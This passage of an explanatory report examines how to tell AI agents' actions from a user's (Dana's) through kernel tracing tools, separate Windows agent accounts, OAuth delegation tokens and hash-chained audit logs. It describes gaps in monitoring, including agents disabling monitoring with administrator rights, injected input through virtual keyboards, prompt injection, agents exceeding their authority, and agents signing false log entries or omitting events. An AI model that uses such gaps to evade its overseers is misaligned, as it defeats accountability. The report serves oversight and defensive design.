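| Agent-Warden | 1,000 cycles of starting processes and handling files | 0.2–1.1% on a PC processor, 3.5% on an ARM processor |
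| AgentLoupe | Claude Code examining a project | 4.5% |
| | Claude Code writing code | 8.0% |
| | Compiling a program | 7.7% |

The AgentSight figures come from three runs per task and the AgentLoupe figures from five. An agent may take a different number of steps each time, so small differences on the first two tasks mean little. Compiling gives a steadier comparison. When Bao and colleagues stopped labels from spreading, AgentLoupe's overhead on that task fell from 7.7 per cent to about zero, which suggests that spreading the labels caused nearly all of the overhead.

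Overhead can be far higher for work that consists mostly of opening files. ContractWarden added 36 to 62 per cent overhead on a physical machine in tests that did little except open, read and close files. Those tests were deliberately extreme, and ContractWarden also checks whether to allow each action. ActPlane, which checks actions too, added 1.9 per cent in a replay of an agent's work and up to 8.4 per cent in a compilation of the Linux kernel.

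### Clicks in an open application

These designs have more trouble with computer-use agents. When an agent clicks Save at 11:40 in a spreadsheet program that Dana opened that morning, the rules about new processes and files can't link the save to the agent. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes agents that worked this way on a Linux desktop, sending their clicks through the Python library pyautogui.

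AgentSight would leave out the save because the spreadsheet program doesn't descend from the agent. It could still have a copy of the model's response, with the click and its time. An investigator could compare that time with the time of the save, as with an agent's own log, but the agent couldn't have altered this copy. The investigator would still have to match the two by hand, and Dana might have been using the same program in the same few seconds.

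Agent-Warden has no rule for clicks. It would mark the save only if the spreadsheet program had already read a marked file, in which case it would also mark Dana's own saves.

With AgentLoupe, the result depends on which connections its rules cover. On a Linux desktop, an agent's clicks often travel through a local socket to the display server, the program that manages windows and passes input to applications. If AgentLoupe doesn't follow that socket, it can't link the clicks to the agent. If it does follow the socket, the display server picks up the agent's label and could pass it to every open application, including the one in which Dana is typing. Bao and colleagues did not test this case.

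The missing information is whether each click came from a physical mouse or a program. *Overhaul* (Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda, 2016), which predates today's agents, recorded something close to this in order to stop malware from secretly using the camera, microphone or clipboard. It modified the display server to distinguish hardware input from program-generated input and report the hardware input to the kernel. When an application asked for the microphone, for example, the kernel allowed the request only if the application had received hardware input within a set time before it.

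An investigator could use the same kind of record to check the save at 11:40. If the spreadsheet program had received no hardware input for several minutes, Dana almost certainly didn't click Save, although the program might have saved the file automatically. If the program had received input, the record would be less helpful because, as Onarlioglu and colleagues concede, their system can't match each input to a precise intention. The system also requires changes to both the kernel and the display server, whereas the eBPF designs work on an unmodified kernel.

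*Witnessd* (2026) proposes comparing two streams of keystrokes, one from the physical device and one that has passed through the window system. Keystrokes that a program injects normally appear only in the second stream, so a keystroke counts as genuine only if it appears in both within 50 milliseconds. On Linux, however, a program with the right permissions can create a virtual keyboard. *InfoGuard* (2023), which used one to pass encrypted messages to other applications, explains that the kernel receives the virtual keyboard's events as if they came from a physical one. A program must open the special file /dev/uinput to create a virtual keyboard, so a kernel sensor could at least record which program did so.

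Labelling where a process came from doesn't solve the problem either. In *OAMAC*, Mohammed and Orak (2026) used eBPF to label processes by whether they began with a person at the machine, a remote login or a background service, and new processes inherit the label. But Mohammed and Orak note that a program driven by a remote desktop tool still runs in a local session, so it gets the label for physical presence. Dana's spreadsheet program would have that label whether she or an agent was clicking, and a coding agent she started from her desktop would probably inherit it too.

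### Tests on Linux, without people

Dana's original laptop ran Windows, where none of the three designs, as published, could label anything. The documentation for eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight* says that recording with eBPF requires Linux and administrator rights. On Windows and macOS, the tool relies on session files that the agents write, so it loses the independence from the agents that made the kernel attractive. Zheng and colleagues note that eBPF is not limited to Linux, but a Windows version would need its own hooks and tests. For now, the designs are better suited to Linux servers, and perhaps to agents that run inside WSL 2, which has its own Linux kernel.

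Reading model traffic narrows the coverage further. AgentSight can't use eBPF to trace Cursor, partly because Cursor sends its messages in a format AgentSight doesn't interpret. AgentLoupe recognises prompts by keywords in the message formats of OpenAI and Anthropic, and its hooks are written for one family of processors. Agent-Warden avoids these limits because it doesn't read model traffic, but someone has to tell it which programs are agents. On any system, an agent that gains administrator rights may be able to switch the monitoring off. Cui and colleagues assume that the agent can't control the kernel in this way, but that assumption may not hold on a developer's own machine.

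No evaluation of the three designs measured whether they could tell a person's actions from an agent's on a shared machine. AgentSight's case studies followed only agents. In the Agent-Warden test, the unrelated program was a script meant to pick up the mark, and AgentLoupe's cases involved a scheduler and a second agent session. Bao and colleagues call for experiments with known causes that count both false and missed links. For Dana's employer, such an experiment would need people and agents to work on the same files for weeks, because labels that look precise after a five-minute task may spread to most of the project within a month.

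## Would separate accounts for agents settle the question?

Dana and her agent are hard to tell apart largely because the agent inherits her account when she starts it. If the agent had its own account, an analyst could use the user field that most logs already contain to see which of them had edited the report at 14:04. The analyst would not need a score, a kernel label or a log of clicks.

Windows has long let several people share a computer, each with their own security identifier (SID), files and permissions. The proposal would treat an agent as one more user.

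### An account and a desktop for the agent

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) announced that Copilot Actions, an experimental computer-use agent, would get its own standard account and an agent workspace, a contained environment with its own desktop. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains that the workspace runs in a separate Windows session and that each agent has its own account. The account can therefore show that an agent acted and which one it was.

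This helps with programs that were already running, which defeat the process tree. If Dana asks the agent to correct a spreadsheet, it opens Excel on its own desktop instead of clicking in her copy:

| Field | Dana saves the file | The agent saves the file |
|---|---|---|
| User identity | CORP\dana | The agent's account |
| Logon session | Her 08:55 login | The agent's session |
| Program | excel.exe | excel.exe |

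Separate accounts also make scheduled tasks easier to attribute. A task that the agent creates for 02:00 would normally run under the agent's account, even though a Windows service starts it. If the agent writes a script that Dana later runs, the file event contains the agent's account and the process event contains hers.

Microsoft's announcements do not describe a new event-log entry for agents. One may not be necessary, because ordinary process events already include an account. But the analyst has to know that the account belongs to an agent, so an organisation would need to keep a list of its agents' SIDs. Microsoft also says Windows should be able to verify agents' actions with a tamper-evident audit log, but it presents this as an aim and doesn't describe a working log.

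In December 2025, the agent workspace was a preview for members of Microsoft's testing programme. It was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) then described a similar separation for other companies' agents through Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which limit the files and network addresses an agent can reach. An agent in an MXC session container has its own account and Windows session. MXC became generally available on 7 October 2026, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*.

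That release did not include everything Microsoft had promised in June. Microsoft had said Windows would give each agent either a local identity or one from Entra, its directory of company accounts, which a company's online services can also recognise. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reported that the Entra controls for separating agents' activity from employees' would come later. NexPanama's *Microsoft celebra Ignite 2026 e impulsa el «ecosistema frontera»* lists Entra identity support among Microsoft's November announcements but does not say whether customers can use it yet.

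### Coding agents that stay in the user's session

Many local agents would keep using their users' accounts even with MXC. Microsoft recommends a process container for coding agents for speed, since developers want quick responses. This container restricts what the agent's code can reach but leaves it in the user's environment. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent already uses one. Such a container could therefore stop Dana's coding agent from opening her private documents but still let it push code under her name.

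Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* offers a partial remedy for agents that run in the user's session. It says Windows can tag the processes an agent drives and the security records those processes carry. If new processes inherited the tag, it would work much like the markers some agents already set. It would remain after the launching program exited, but it wouldn't cover the agent's clicks in a copy of Excel that was already open.

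Process containers can also produce reports. In MXC's learning mode, Windows blocks and records forbidden operations, while in permissive mode it records them but lets them through. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* notes that these reports exist only for process containers on Windows. If the agent tried to open Dana's saved passwords against the rules, a report could show that the attempt came from inside the container. A git push that the rules allow would not appear, because the reports cover only forbidden operations.

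### A computer that only agents use

Windows 365 for Agents separates the agent from the user more thoroughly by giving the agent a separate computer. Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026) announced its general availability in June. For each task, the agent takes a Cloud PC, a Windows computer in a data centre, from a shared pool and signs in with its own Entra identity. The service resets the machine when the task ends.

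Microsoft reserves these machines for agents, so an investigator doesn't have to separate an agent's clicks from those of a person at the same screen. But resetting a machine when a task ends removes the evidence left on it, so the investigator has to rely on whatever records other services received before then.

Entra records the agent's sign-ins, and Microsoft provides a filter called "Is Agent" to find them. A separate audit log records changes to the directory, such as the creation of an account. Its agentType field can have these values, among others:

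| Value | What it describes |
|---|---|
| notAgentic | An ordinary user, application or service identity |
| agenticApp | A blueprint, the template from which an organisation creates agent identities |
| agenticAppInstance | One particular agent identity |
| agentIDuser | A user account that belongs to an agent |

The audit log can show an agent as the initiator, performer or target of an operation. A blueprint identifier links agents that an organisation created from the same template, so an investigator who finds one misbehaving agent can look for the others. Programs that collect the log through Microsoft's Graph interface must specifically request some newer values, including agentIDuser, which identifies an agent's user account. Otherwise, the copy in a company's own log system may lack them.

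These fields describe the identity, not whoever is using it. If Dana's local agent signs in with her ordinary credentials, Entra has no separate agent identity to record, so the value notAgentic doesn't prove that a person acted.

A sign-in record doesn't show what the agent did afterwards either. For Cloud PCs, Microsoft says it connects prompts, tool use and outcomes across Entra, Defender and Purview, its product for controlling and auditing data. In principle, an investigator could then trace a request from Dana's prompt to a changed file. Microsoft also claims that "every action is correctly attributed across the full delegation chain", but its documentation gives no error rates.

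### Naming the person and the agent together

If a log contains only the agent's account, Dana's employer can tell which agent acted but not whose work it was doing. A delegation record identifies both the agent and the person it was working for, and typically comes from a token that the agent presents to an online service.

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to a service without giving it the user's password. An extension called token exchange, defined in RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another. Suppose Dana asks an agent for sales figures from a company database. The exchange could work like this:

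1. The agent sends the company's identity server a token for Dana (the subject token) and one for itself (the actor token).
2. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Dana.
3. It issues a new token, which the agent presents to the database.

The relevant part of the new token might look like this, with invented names:

```
{
  "sub": "dana@corp.example",
  "act": { "sub": "sales-agent" }
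}
```

Here "sub" identifies the subject, the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" identifies the actor. The server normally signs the token, so the agent can't change either name without invalidating the signature. If the sales agent passes part of the task to a chart agent, another exchange can nest the earlier actor inside the new one:

```
{
  "sub": "dana@corp.example",
  "act": {
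    "sub": "chart-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "sales-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one currently using the token. RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies only Dana, so the database's log would be no more informative than GitHub's record of the agent's push.

These names can help an investigator only if the database keeps them in its own log. *Agent identity*, from the cloud database company Snowflake, documents support for exchanged tokens that identify the actor as an agent. The query would belong to Dana's session, but a column called agent_type would show that an external agent ran it. Another column can list the agents involved, starting with the one closest to the data.

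Both columns are empty when no agent was involved, but Snowflake warns that it does not recognise agents under every login method. If Dana's agent used only an access token she had created for herself, Snowflake would treat the session as an ordinary one. An empty column therefore means only that Snowflake did not identify an agent, and one may still have been involved.

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* advises against letting agents reuse human credentials, because doing so makes agents' actions impossible to distinguish from people's in audit logs. It rates the risk of ignoring this advice as high. It also advises against having several agents share one account.

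AWS recommends giving each type of agent a dedicated role, which is an identity with its own permissions. The role's name should show that it belongs to an agent, and the organisation should block agents from switching to human roles. AWS also suggests tagging the roles, but the tags don't appear in every log event, so analysts should search mainly by role name.

When an agent works for a person, AWS wants it to pass along information about that person without taking over their credentials. One of the designs it describes puts the agent in the "sub" field and the user in a custom field called "onBehalfOf". This reverses the order in the RFC 8693 example:

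| Record | Where Dana appears | Where the agent appears |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693 token | sub | act |
| AWS's custom token | onBehalfOf | sub |
| Snowflake's query history | The session's user | agent_type |

An analyst who searched the "sub" field in both kinds of token for Dana would miss her in AWS's version. Whoever combines the logs has to map the fields to each other first.

NIST is working on how such standards should apply to agents. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper calling for demonstration projects, VentureBeat reported in May. Biometric Update has reported ten principles from NIST on agent identity and authorization. Principles and demonstrations can guide companies, but they don't yet give every log the same fields.

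### Logs that expose later changes

Even a record with the right names is of little use if someone can rewrite it. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a log designed to reveal such changes. For each action, the agent uses a secret key to sign a record that includes its identifier, the time and the type of action.

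The log then ties the records together with hashes. In the paper's worked example, each new hash covers both the latest event and the previous hash:

R₀ = H(E₀)

R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ E₁)

R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ E₂)

E₀ to E₂ are the events, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two items before hashing. Suppose E₀ is Dana's approval to publish a demo, E₁ is the agent's choice of folder, and E₂ is the push. An auditor saves R₂. If someone later edits E₀ so that Dana appears to have approved the whole project, R₀, R₁ and R₂ all change, and the recalculated R₂ no longer matches the auditor's copy.

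Without the auditor's copy, whoever controls the log could recalculate every hash after the edit. The signatures add protection because that person would also need Dana's key to sign a changed approval in her name.

For long logs, Malkapuram and colleagues use a Merkle tree, which hashes each event separately, then combines the hashes in pairs until one root hash remains. To check that an event belongs to a log of a million events, an auditor needs only about 20 other hashes. The log server regularly signs the current root. An auditor with an older root can also check that the newer log extends the old one without rewriting it.

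None of this shows that an event was true when it entered the log. In the paper's example, an official signs an approval under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. That approval becomes E₀, the "root of trust" for everything that follows. The signature shows that someone used the official's key. Malkapuram and colleagues assume that an earlier enrolment process correctly tied the key to the official, so the proof depends on something the log can't verify.

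Dana's signing key could be the weak point on her laptop. If the agent or malware can use the key, it can sign an approval that she never gave. Because the signature would be valid, the log would store the false approval just as it stores a real one.

The paper says agents "cannot fabricate or modify evidence without detection". The design supports this claim for changes to events already in the log, but an agent could still sign a false report before adding it. It could also act without logging an event, and the remaining hashes would still match. A separate EDR record might expose the omission. The paper presents no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how the design performs in practice.

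### Dana's files and sign-ins

An agent is useful to Dana partly because it can work with her files and the services she has signed in to. An agent with its own account loses that access until someone grants it again.

In the Windows preview, Microsoft limited agents to six folders in the user's profile (Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos) and places open to every account. Later preview versions ask for consent by default, and Dana can allow access always, be asked each time, or refuse. If asked each time, Dana may start approving requests by reflex, which NIST warns about. It is easier to allow access always, but an agent that follows a prompt injection could then reach all six folders without asking.

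Those folders also don't include the GitHub token that git saved under Dana's account, so the agent needs its own credentials to push code from a separate account. If it gets its own GitHub account, both the laptop's log and GitHub's will identify the agent. If Dana signs in to GitHub inside the agent's workspace instead, the laptop will record the push under the agent's account, but GitHub will record it under hers.

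AWS describes a vault for agents that run in its cloud, which stores tokens for outside services separately for each agent and each user. An agent can reuse a valid token without asking Dana to sign in again, so a delegation record with her name on it doesn't show that she was present when the agent acted.

### Who gave the instruction?

A delegation record also doesn't show that Dana asked for a particular action. Suppose she asks the sales agent for a monthly total, and a prompt injection then makes it read the customer list. The agent can use the same token for both queries, and that token names Dana as the subject and the agent as the actor. The token alone can't show which query she asked for, but a record of her prompt would help.

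Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security and trust officer, told VentureBeat that his company regularly sees agents pass every identity check and then exceed their authority. Cisco sells identity controls for agents, but his distinction is sound. Correctly identifying a finance agent doesn't establish that it should have read every financial record.

Separate accounts do make it easier to set tighter limits on agents. Snowflake can hide sensitive columns from an agent even when the user is allowed to see them, and it can restrict the agent to reading data. A company loses much of this benefit if it copies an employee's permissions to the agent's account. The logs would identify the agent correctly, but the agent could do as much damage as before. Kayne McGladrey, a senior member of the engineering association IEEE, told VentureBeat that copying permissions in this way is the usual practice.

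A person can also act through the agent's account. Microsoft designed the agent workspace so users can watch the agent and take control at any time. If Dana takes over and deletes a paragraph in Word, Word is still running under the agent's account. The user field would then show the agent's account for something Dana did, and a dishonest employee could do this on purpose.

Windows could reduce this problem by recording when each takeover starts and ends, though Microsoft's announcement of the workspace doesn't mention such a record. Cloud PCs reserved for agents avoid this kind of takeover, but Dana could still tell the agent to delete the paragraph.

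### The cost of running more accounts

Separate accounts also create work for users and administrators. Microsoft said that in the preview, Windows would not sleep while Copilot had an active conversation, and a user shutting down the computer might see a warning that someone else was still using it. On some company machines, management profiles created for agents remained after the agents had finished. Microsoft said it was fixing the leftover profiles, and for the other two problems it advised closing the conversation or Copilot.

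The number of accounts could become a larger problem. Grieco told VentureBeat that businesses were talking about 500 agents per employee. At that rate, a company with 1,000 employees would have half a million agents. If each agent had its own account, the company would need to record who was responsible for the account, review what it could access and remove it when the work ended. Without that upkeep, an analyst could find an unfamiliar SID in the log and have no way to learn which agent had used it.
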